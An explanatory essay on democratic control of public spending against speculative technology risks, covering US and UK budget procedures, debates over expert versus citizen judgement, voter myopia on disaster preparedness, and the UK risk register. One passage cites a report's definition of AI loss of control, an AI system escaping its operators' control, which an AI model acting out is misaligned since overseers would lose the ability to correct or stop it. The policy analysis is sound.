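# Democratic Control of Public Spending on Emerging-Technology Risk

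## How public money for technology risk is decided

Governments spend public money to guard against dangers from new technology that have not yet caused harm on a large scale. For example, officials test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities and prepare for diseases that someone might design in a laboratory. The sums are mostly small compared with a national budget, but they come from taxes, so elected representatives have to decide how much to spend on this work and need some control over the officials and scientists who do it. For both purposes, they rely on budget and audit procedures that legislatures developed over three centuries to pay for armies, roads and pensions.

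### The chain of accountability

Voters delegate the running of public programmes in steps. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries since 1945, identifies four: voters choose representatives, parliament entrusts power to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet divides the work among its members, and ministers direct civil servants. Accountability runs in the reverse order. The head of an agency answers to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election.

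In a presidential system such as the American one, voters elect the legislature and the president separately, and both direct the agencies. Congress does so mainly through laws and money, and the president mainly through appointments. In an earlier essay also titled *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, the political scientist Kaare Strøm (2000) argued that parliamentary systems make decisions more efficiently, but that their drawbacks include ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency.

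In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability narrowly. Someone is accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to a particular person or body, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and if they may then face consequences. An agency that puts all its documents online is transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable under this definition, because no particular body has to read the documents or can act on them.

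One body can question an agency while another imposes the consequences. Auditors, as Bovens pointed out, can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy. Parliament does that by pressing the minister, who presses the head of the agency. The consequence may be a resignation, a veto or bad publicity, and for a small technical agency it is often a cut to the next year's budget.

### How the United States makes a budget

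Under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only when Congress has passed a law providing it. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (James Saturno, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, describes the yearly cycle that developed around this rule. Since 1921, agencies have sent their budget requests to the president, who combines them into a single request to Congress. Congress can change any figure in it.

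Budget planning starts early. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where the government tests AI systems. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in June 2026 NIST was operating on its 2026 budget, Congress was still working on the 2027 budget, and officials were drawing up the request for 2028. Fiscal year 2028 begins on 1 October 2027, so officials were guessing at needs more than fifteen months ahead in a field that changes quickly.

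Congress then acts through two kinds of law. An authorization sets up a programme and may limit spending on it, but for programmes of this kind it provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. Different committees write the two, and the House has had a rule since the 1830s that authorization should come first. But Saturno notes that Congress has no duty to fund what it has authorized, and that an appropriation without an authorization is still legally valid once enacted.

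In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting the bill would not by itself fund the centre. Congress had already appropriated money for CAISI without the bill.

Congress normally appropriates money through 12 bills. One subcommittee in each chamber writes each bill, dividing a fixed total. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), the bill that funds NIST also funds the FBI, federal prisons, NASA and weather forecasting, among others, and totaled $82.6 billion in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies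 Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a "careful balance between the competing priorities" of law enforcement, national security, economic development, science and space.

Under this arrangement, extra money for AI testing at CAISI competes most directly with spending on prisons and weather satellites. Hospitals and roads get their federal money through other bills or through standing laws, such as those behind Social Security, which commit the government to payments without a yearly vote and account for most federal spending. Congress comes closest to weighing the risk of an AI catastrophe against hospital care when it divides the total among the 12 subcommittees, where the budget of a centre of CAISI's size is negligible.

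Congress seldom finishes its spending bills on time, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies running at their existing level of funding. *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) says the first stopgap usually lasts until November or December and is then extended, with the final bills passing between December and May. President Trump signed the act that funds NIST for fiscal 2026 on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the year it covered. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that Congress had completed none of the 12 bills for fiscal 2027 when it passed a stopgap lasting to 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that by the end of November another stopgap was the most likely next step, and that one senator on the appropriations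 committee expected it to run into February or March. A new programme that needs to grow stays the same size under a stopgap unless Congress writes in an exception.

After the money has gone out, the Government Accountability Office, which Congress created in the same 1921 act, serves as independent auditor.

### How Britain makes a budget

In Britain, only the government may propose public spending. The Institute for Government's *Government spending* traces this principle to at least 1713. Members of Parliament (MPs) outside the government can propose cutting a department's budget but not raising it. One who thinks the country spends too little on preparing for engineered diseases can make speeches and ask questions, but cannot propose an amendment to add the money.

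The larger choices come in the spending review, when the Treasury negotiates spending limits with each department for several years ahead. The review covers about 40% of public spending, according to Ruth Fox (2025) in *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review?*, because it leaves out costs that move with demand, such as pensions, benefits and debt interest. MPs can question the chancellor, the finance minister, about the review, but they do not vote on it.

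MPs vote on the estimates, the government's yearly requests for money for each department. The Hansard Society's *How does Parliament approve Government spending?* traces the practice of granting money a year at a time to the revolution of 1688–89, after which Parliament legalised a standing army but paid for it only twelve months in advance. AISI, the British government's AI testing and research body, gets its money this way, as part of its parent department's estimate.

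Select committees, groups of MPs that each shadow one department, examine the estimates first. The full House then debates only a few. MPs approve most of them in bundles, which they can only accept or reject whole, and they almost never reject one. In 2017 Charles Walker, then chair of the Commons committee on procedure, complained that the House had authorised £638.6 billion over three days of debate "with barely a mention of the sums". The Institute for Government quotes him in arguing that Parliament's role is too weak.

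The stronger British checks apply to individual officials. Each central government body has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for whether spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. Under the government guidance *Public spending* (2021), an accounting officer who thinks a plan fails those tests can ask the minister for a formal direction to go ahead, which the department then normally publishes. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) describes the office as working for Parliament and independent of government. The Public Accounts Committee, made up of MPs, usually draws on the office's reports when it questions accounting officers in public hearings. It is harder for an official to vouch for the value of work against a disaster whose probability nobody knows than for the value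 of a bridge.

### Why speculative risk fits badly

A speculative risk here means a possible harm with no record of past cases from which to calculate its probability. By contrast, engineers can estimate the risk of flooding from decades of river levels. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, prepared for Parliament by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that global catastrophes and human extinction are harder to assess than floods, earthquakes or terrorist attacks because they are complex and unprecedented. It acknowledges, however, that some global catastrophes, such as the Black Death, have happened.

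The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system escapes its operators' control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report records wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged such scenarios weakly plausible on the evidence so far. A budget committee deciding whether to fund testing for this risk has no average of past losses to consult. It pays for the testing this year, and any benefit may arrive under a different government.

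Worse, the committee may never see the benefit, because a decade without a disaster looks the same whether the testers prevented one or none was coming. This weakens accountability, since the agency's head has no visible result to explain and legislators cannot easily tell whether to reward the agency or cut its funding. Legislators also have trouble finding neutral advice. Many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and those companies have a stake in what the testers find. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 the American congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the CAISI bill, told colleagues of a concern that advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies".

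Natural pandemics give forecasters a starting point for estimating the danger from engineered pathogens, such as a virus altered to spread more easily, but they cannot show how often people will make and release something worse. As a result, informed estimates differ widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) drew on a tournament in which both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated such dangers. The superforecasters' median answers imply that biological catastrophes would kill an average of 0.0021% of humanity a year during the dangerous period the paper models. The experts' forecasts imply 0.0385%, about 18 times as much. In a world of eight billion people, those rates equal roughly 170,000 and 3 million deaths a year.

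A country that detects an outbreak early also protects its neighbours, but its own taxpayers pay for the detection. Each government therefore has a reason to spend less than would be best for the world as a whole, and to hope that others will do the work.

Each of these difficulties also arises outside new technology. An army that deters an invasion has no visible result to show for it either, and Parliament has still voted money for an army every year since the seventeenth century. But past wars provide evidence about the risk of invasion, and the generals who advise on defence do not usually work for the enemy. Speculative technological risks can present all the difficulties at once.

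### Two claims and three decisions

Supporters of funding this work through the ordinary budget argue that it should answer to elected bodies because it uses public money and public power. They also argue that it should compete with other public needs for money, because every pound or dollar has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money. Some critics worry that politicians who face voters every few years will neglect dangers that are decades away, while others worry that open competition favours the harms that are easiest to count.

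A legislature could accept either claim without the other. It might give an agency a fixed ten-year fund, protected from competing demands, and still summon the agency's head every spring to explain what the fund achieved. The British spending review is close to the reverse, since departments compete for money in negotiations on which the Commons never votes.

People who argue about either claim also tend to treat three decisions as one: how much risk to accept, how much to spend, and which projects to fund.

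A legislature can decide which risks to accept without making a budget decision. It could, for example, require companies that make DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, at little cost to the treasury. How strict to be is partly a matter of values. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper about physics experiments with a remote chance of destroying the Earth, suggests limits on the yearly chance of catastrophe far below one in a million billion. With eight billion people alive, even a chance of one in a million billion means an expected toll of one death in about 125,000 years. The paper accepts that such a limit might be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and costs in money. It also argues that a favourable comparison could show only that the risk is worth taking, never that it is negligible.

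How much to spend on a risk depends on how far the money would reduce it. Spending on a grave risk is a poor use of funds if no known research would reduce it, while a fairly small risk may be cheap to cut. Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's authorization to $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal. He conceded, as Roll Call reported, that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

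Legislators usually let agencies choose projects, and agencies have different priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute covers loss of control of AI, while its US counterpart, CAISI, concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Members of Congress sometimes choose projects themselves. Of the $1,249 million that NIST's research account received for fiscal 2026, $405 million went to projects chosen by members, generally for their own districts and states, according to figures from Gates and Szakal. For 2027, the House spending bill gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president requested and added $275 million for members' projects.

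## Deciding who should set the priorities

Much of the early case for public action on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, came from a small group of academics. Two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, thought this was a poor basis for decisions that affect everyone. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), they urged their colleagues to state their moral assumptions openly and to give the public a say over the field's policy recommendations. The revised version, published as a book chapter under the same title (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), argues that such choices should be made democratically because avoiding extinction is a communal project, diverse groups judge better than narrow ones, and democracies restrain extreme measures.

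### The values behind the advice

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists value moving beyond present human biology, for instance towards much longer lives or greater intelligence. Total utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, and count the happiness of a person who might come to exist as much as that of someone already alive. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

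These beliefs change what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers helped found the field, classified a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share this outlook is strongest for philosophers. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey by the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who responded were men. Cremer and Kemp had much less evidence about the general public. They cite two early studies, in which support for the field's intuitions varied with context and wording, and call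 for more research. They also accept that a rare view can be correct.

The complaint matters more to a budget committee when it chooses remedies, because people disagree more about those than about whether extinction would be bad. Someone can want defences against an engineered virus without holding any of the three beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp expect people with most moral outlooks to agree that extinction would be bad. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, rates AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century. Cremer and Kemp object that it recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping the technology. Someone who does not see technological maturity as humanity's goal might well prefer delay. A committee that asks such a field for technical advice may therefore get recommendations that depend on the field's values.

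### A project that belongs to everyone

Cremer and Kemp argue that if everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, anyone who wants to exclude some people from the decision needs a compelling reason. They propose putting policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and then seeking approval from a wider pool of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk.

The principle is hard to apply within one country. A virus released in one place could kill people everywhere, so the principle implies that humanity should decide how much risk to accept, and no national parliament represents humanity. A parliament does represent its country's taxpayers, so the argument supports its authority over the size of a budget more directly than its authority over how much risk the world should accept. Even so, a parliament is accountable to millions of the people at risk, unlike a research institute or a private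 donor, which is accountable to hardly any of them.

Bearing a risk also gives people a better claim to some decisions than to others. A patient decides whether to have an operation and leaves the choice of instruments to the surgeon. Similarly, citizens could insist on deciding which dangers to tolerate without wanting to choose between two methods of screening DNA.

### Whether diverse groups judge better

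Cremer and Kemp's claim about judgement rests largely on a result from social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Hong and Page built a computer model in which simple programs, called agents, look for the best solution to a problem. As Holman, Berger and colleagues explain in *Diversity and Democracy*, the problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, with higher values representing better solutions.

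Each agent has three different numbers, in a fixed order. An agent with the numbers 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1987 first checks the value three steps ahead, at point 1990. If that value is lower, the agent stays where it is and checks eight steps ahead, at point 1995. If the value there is higher, it moves to that point and checks two steps ahead, then three again. It stops when none of its numbers leads to a higher value.

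If the numbers run from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible agents. The modellers start each one from every point on the ring and rank the agents by the average value they reach. They then compare a team of the nine best with nine picked at random. In each team, when one agent gets stuck, the next takes over from the same point. The random team usually ends up higher. Page argues that the best agents resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, a critic of the result, reran the simulation with numbers up to 20, and three of her ten best agents used the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders.

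The paper also contains a theorem, which Hong and Page sum up as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns a finite set of solutions, one of which is the best, and a set of problem solvers, who can each exchange a solution for another that is at least as good. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes misses the best solution, that for each other solution at least one solver will exchange it, and that one solver has the highest average score. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a random group does better than the same number of top performers from a random pool.

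The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this result to argue for democracy, notably in *Democratic Reason*. She argues that because nobody can predict what problems a country will face, nobody can know which ways of thinking it will need, and including everyone is the easiest way to include the useful ones. Where a smaller body has to decide, she would replace elected representatives with people chosen by lot. Her argument therefore supports a citizens' assembly more than an elected budget committee.

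#### Objections to the theorem

Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, used a die to show how little the theorem proves. Each face stands for one of six problem-solving agents, of whom Agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws pick a group of fifty that almost certainly includes all six agents (the chance that one is missing is below one in a thousand). If the die is thrown 10,000 times instead, the best fifty from the result will all be copies of Agent 1. The theorem assumes that copies of one agent achieve no more together than that agent does alone, and its assumptions also imply that all six together always succeed. The first group therefore wins, but only because the theorem compares all six agents with one who, by assumption, sometimes fails. Thompson also found that the published version was false without the further condition that no two solutions have the same value.

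*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows that the theorem's assumptions also imply that a large enough random group always finds the right answer and its members always agree on it. Landemore, however, has written that deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

Another assumption on Romaniega's list, that all the solvers agree on how good each solution is, matters more for public budgets because members of a legislature disagree about this. One might accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research, while another would refuse, and searching together for longer will not resolve their disagreement. Cremer and Kemp thus rely on a theorem that assumes shared values, just after arguing that values differ.

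Landemore also draws on a related result about forecasts. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how far they differ. She concludes that one more unit of diversity improves a group's forecast as much as one more unit of individual ability. Romaniega replies that diversity and ability cannot vary separately in this way. For example, if the true number is 10 and two forecasters guess 8 and 12, their average is right. If the second guesses 20 instead, the group is far more diverse, but its average is 14.

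#### Replies, and what survives

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem, calling Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to its validity, though it credits her paper's discussion of randomness. Thompson had found that teams assembled to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random teams, which suggested to her that random selection, rather than diversity, explained the result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original reading and asks scholars to measure diversity more carefully.

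The measure of diversity does seem to matter. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares agents' numbers position by position, so agents with 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they use the same numbers. Holman and colleagues instead built a team that repeated as few numbers as possible, and on the original problem it beat every other team they tried.

Holman and colleagues mainly doubted that the "best" agents in the original model had real ability. Someone with real expertise should do well repeatedly on problems of the same kind. In the original model, an agent's score on one half of the ring predicts only about 1% of the variation in scores on the other half, so the "best" agents were mostly lucky. Holman and colleagues then made neighbouring points more alike, so that agents who did well on one part of the ring tended to do well on the rest. Once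 the ring was smooth enough, teams of the best agents beat random teams.

Other changes to the model had mixed effects. With teams of three, the best agents did better than diverse groups under most settings. A wider range of numbers helped diverse teams, as did letting all the agents propose a move at once instead of taking turns. When agents proposed moves simultaneously and the problems were smoother, conditions the researchers considered more realistic, the most successful teams mixed experts with randomly chosen members.

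*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, also advises against reading such results too broadly. Earlier research outside these models offers a rough guide. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, it found that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and individual ability matters more when it solves hard technical problems. A mixed panel might therefore be useful for estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic, while specialists should design the vaccine. This is a reason to put outsiders on expert panels, but it does not show that a parliament would judge better than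 the panel.

### A check on extreme measures

People who believe that the whole future is at stake may come to accept terrible harm in the present. Cremer and Kemp give the example of a plan to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in humanity's chance of spreading through space. They argue that some calculations in the field could justify such a plan, and that ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse it. They add that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

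The evidence on famine and war compares whole political systems, which differ in their courts and newspapers as well as their elections, so it is weak evidence about who should control a single research budget. Elected bodies have also adopted drastic measures. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as one example of sweeping emergency powers.

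Cremer and Kemp's argument does support giving elected bodies a veto. A legislature that can refuse a mass surveillance scheme provides the safeguard they want, even if it never chooses a research project. A veto can do harm if voters are too cautious, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public is far too fearful of nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

Democracies are credited with preventing famine, but they do not prevent malnutrition. One possible reason is that famine is sudden and conspicuous, while chronic hunger rarely makes the news. If voters punish governments mainly for harms they can see, elections may give little protection against a disaster that has not yet happened.

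### What voters reward

American disaster policy provides some evidence on this point. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of votes, federal spending and disaster damage for almost all of the roughly 3,100 US counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, and totaled each for the three years before every election.

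They then estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, controlling for the party's previous result there, the damage the county had suffered, lasting differences between counties and national swings. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. They estimated that the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government began and finished a project within a single presidential term.

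Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after discounting later benefits and allowing for depreciation. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. For each dollar of relief, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election.

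Direct relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief that benefited a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for anyone who wants politicians to compete over AI testing or disease surveillance, which protect people without paying them directly.

The $15 figure is an average, so the next dollar would achieve less if officials had already funded the most useful projects. The comparison with new technology is also imperfect, but the difference probably weakens the case for elected control. Floods and storms recur, so voters have had many chances to learn what preparation is worth, whereas they have had none with speculative risks.

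A large disaster can change voters' priorities for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a measure to finance $4.1 billion of flood defences. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern, although that question was somewhat stricter.

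#### How far the finding counts against elected control

*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, challenges the idea that the public is short-sighted. Drawing on 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, it reports that legislators typically underestimate how much voters care about preparation.

This is compatible with the election results. People may favour preparation when a researcher asks, but not know when they vote whether their government has paid for any. If so, publicity might help. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable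 in those counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it.

Their main result also leaves politicians some freedom. Voters did not reward preparedness, so politicians have little electoral reason to start such a programme, but voters did not detectably punish it either. A president who pays for it mainly gives up the votes that the same money would have won if spent on relief. The $20 million a year that the House science committee proposed for CAISI comes to $80 million over a four-year term. At $27,000 a vote, spending that on relief would win about 3,000 votes across the whole country, which gives a president little electoral reason to refuse the programme.

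### People without a vote

Extinction would deprive future people of life, and they cannot vote. Nor can foreigners, who make up most of the potential victims of a global catastrophe. An elected government gets no votes from either group for protecting them. This objection applies even if voters are perfectly informed, because they could still prefer to spend the money on themselves.

Protecting present voters often protects people who cannot vote, too. Cremer and Kemp expect people to reject catastrophic risks that might kill them, and a policy that prevents a pandemic next year also helps everyone born afterwards. Self-interest gives voters less reason to support action against dangers a century away, or measures that mostly benefit people abroad.

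Letting experts decide would not give the missing groups a vote either. Future people cannot dismiss a scientist or a minister. The practical problem is finding someone to speak for them, and several legislatures, including those of Wales and Israel, have created an office to do so.

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and makes a commissioner the guardian of future generations' interests. The commissioner can review how a public body takes account of the future and make recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or decides on an alternative, and it must publish its response. The commissioner cannot block a decision or impose a fine.

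The office cost about £1.5 million a year in its early years, or roughly 50 pence for each resident of Wales. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport that was expected to cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe influenced the decision. A second commissioner took over in 2023.

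Israel gave its guardian more power. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created an internal Commission for Future Generations, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from state bodies. He was also entitled to time to comment on bills affecting future generations, in fields including health and technology, so in practice he could delay legislation. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. They appointed no successor when Shoham's term ended in 2006, and abolished the post in 2010.

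Two cases cannot settle the matter, but the Israeli one shows how hard it is to give a guardian real power, because politicians can usually abolish an office that obstructs them. They can more easily tolerate a commissioner who can only ask for reasons, but they can also ignore one more easily. In both countries, elected politicians still decided how much risk to accept, how much to spend and which projects to fund.

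Foreigners have no equivalent spokesman in either system. Governments sometimes act for them through treaties and aid, but voters at home judge the results. An international panel of experts might weigh foreign lives more equally, but it would need money from national governments, each of which has a reason to let the others pay.

### Neglected dangers and expert knowledge

A majority may also overlook a danger that only a few specialists have noticed. The study of existential risk, for example, developed around a few universities with large gifts from private donors. If every project had needed majority support, some of that work might never have begun.

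Elected control of public money does not require that, however, because a legislature can set aside a small sum for unfashionable ideas without voting on each one. Specialists also neglect things. Cremer and Kemp complain that their own field prefers dangers with a dramatic story, such as AI, to climate change, about which scientists have far more data. The complaint about AI is weaker now that government bodies test real systems for dangerous abilities, but it is still a fair warning that members of a small community can all overlook the same risk.

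The remaining argument is that experts know more. Some philosophers even defend epistocracy, or government by the knowledgeable, and Romaniega argues that Hong and Page's framework, properly applied, would support a version of it. A budget committee cannot determine through discussion whether a test for dangerous AI abilities works.

The test that Holman and colleagues propose, repeated success on similar problems, helps show the scope of this argument. They illustrate it with Robert Hodgson's study of wine judges at the California State Fair, in which he served the judges the same wine several times without telling them. Only about a tenth of the judges in any year marked it consistently, and consistency in one year did not predict consistency in the next, so the judges who looked reliable had been lucky.

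Specialists in speculative risk can pass such a test for part of their work. A laboratory can show repeatedly that it detects dangerous DNA sequences, and other laboratories can check the results. But nobody can show a record of correctly predicting human extinction, and the estimates of subject experts and superforecasters on biological catastrophe differed about 18-fold in the tournament described earlier, a sign of how little anyone can demonstrate here. The argument from knowledge is therefore strong for letting experts choose projects and weaker for relying on their estimates of the overall danger. Experts have no special authority on how much danger people ought to accept.

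### Dividing the decisions

One common compromise is for elected bodies to set the aims, the budget and the acceptable level of risk, and for experts to choose the projects. Britain applies a version of this to research under the Haldane principle. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 defines it as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by other scientists. Ministers still decide how much money the research funding body receives.

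The arrangement suits the evidence on expertise, but a panel's scientific judgments can still involve choices about values. A panel that always prefers research on making advanced AI safe to research on how governments might slow it down has made such a choice, even if it judged each proposal on scientific merit. Legislators can limit this by dividing the money between broad aims themselves. They can also require a mixed panel, though the simulations of Holman and colleagues support this only weakly.

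Cremer and Kemp would give citizens a larger role. Deliberative assemblies would examine the policies that experts propose, and a wider public would approve them, so citizens would decide how much risk to accept. Researchers would still choose their own studies, but their profession would be more varied. Cremer and Kemp do not say who should set the budget, and without a separate rule the legislature would continue to set it.

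A third possibility is an independent body modeled on a central bank. Governments made central banks independent partly because a politician can cut interest rates before an election and leave a successor to deal with the inflation. Politicians face a similar temptation to spend on relief and neglect preparation. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the British government defines the inflation target, now 2%, and a nine-member committee at the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. The government can override the committee only in extreme economic circumstances and has to put its order before Parliament.

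Applied to technology risk, this model would have elected politicians decide how much risk to accept and the independent body choose the projects. Either could decide how much to spend. A central bank can change interest rates without asking for money, but a body that pays for laboratories and testers needs a budget. The legislature could fix a sum for several years and let the body divide it. Alternatively, the body could set its own budget within a ceiling. This would better protect preparation from electoral pressure, but elected politicians would no longer decide how to weigh AI testing against hospitals.

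The harder problem is setting a target that can be checked. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and when it misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to write to the chancellor to explain why. A legislature could write into law that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic must stay below some figure, but no statistician could report whether the agency had met it.

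## Estimating a risk that has no track record

A legislature has to rely on people's judgement to estimate how likely a speculative risk is. Officials can score the worst plausible version of each danger, experts can give probabilities, forecasters can compete in tournaments, and engineers can break a disaster into steps and estimate the likelihood of each. None of these methods can replace a record of past cases, but each gives a committee reasoning to question.

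### Britain's risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a fuller internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) encourages departments to consult their chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and outside academics. Expert panels then challenge the result.

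Officials give each scenario two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains that the likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, which can change more quickly. Likelihood scores from 1 to 5 correspond to chances of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance in five years, or roughly 1–6% a year.

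The grid is useful for comparing a flood with a cyberattack, but it works badly at the extremes. Chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion both score 1 for likelihood. Since the impact scale stops at 5, human extinction could score no higher than a national power cut, which the guide rates as catastrophic.

The choice of scenario can matter more than the scores. In the 2017 register, officials gave pandemic flu and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, 4. The second category included new coronaviruses. Officials expected flu to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, and an emerging disease to kill up to 100. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the chair of a committee on extreme risks put the actual toll of COVID-19 at about 211,000. The government had rehearsed a large outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2016, so officials could imagine a worse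 case than the one they published.

### The House of Lords inquiry

A committee of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, spent a year examining the government's system for assessing national risks. It heard 85 witnesses and read a confidential version of the assessment. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), its report, concluded that the process was biased against unlikely but very harmful events, and that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could create false confidence.

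The committee asked for several scenarios wherever a risk could take several forms and a second grid that plots impact against the country's vulnerability. It wanted officials to look five years ahead and to add a 15-year assessment for slow, unlikely or especially serious risks. It also asked the government to publish the assessment unless doing so would directly endanger national security.

The Cabinet Office replied in March 2022 in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It agreed in principle with this group of proposals, accepted many of them and described its own review of the method, which the Royal Academy of Engineering had contributed to. The current register covers the next five years for non-malicious risks, but its guide still describes only a grid of likelihood and impact, with no score for vulnerability.

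### AI in the current register

The guide treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses a different method to assess them. AI affects the main register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies. The guide's example is that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

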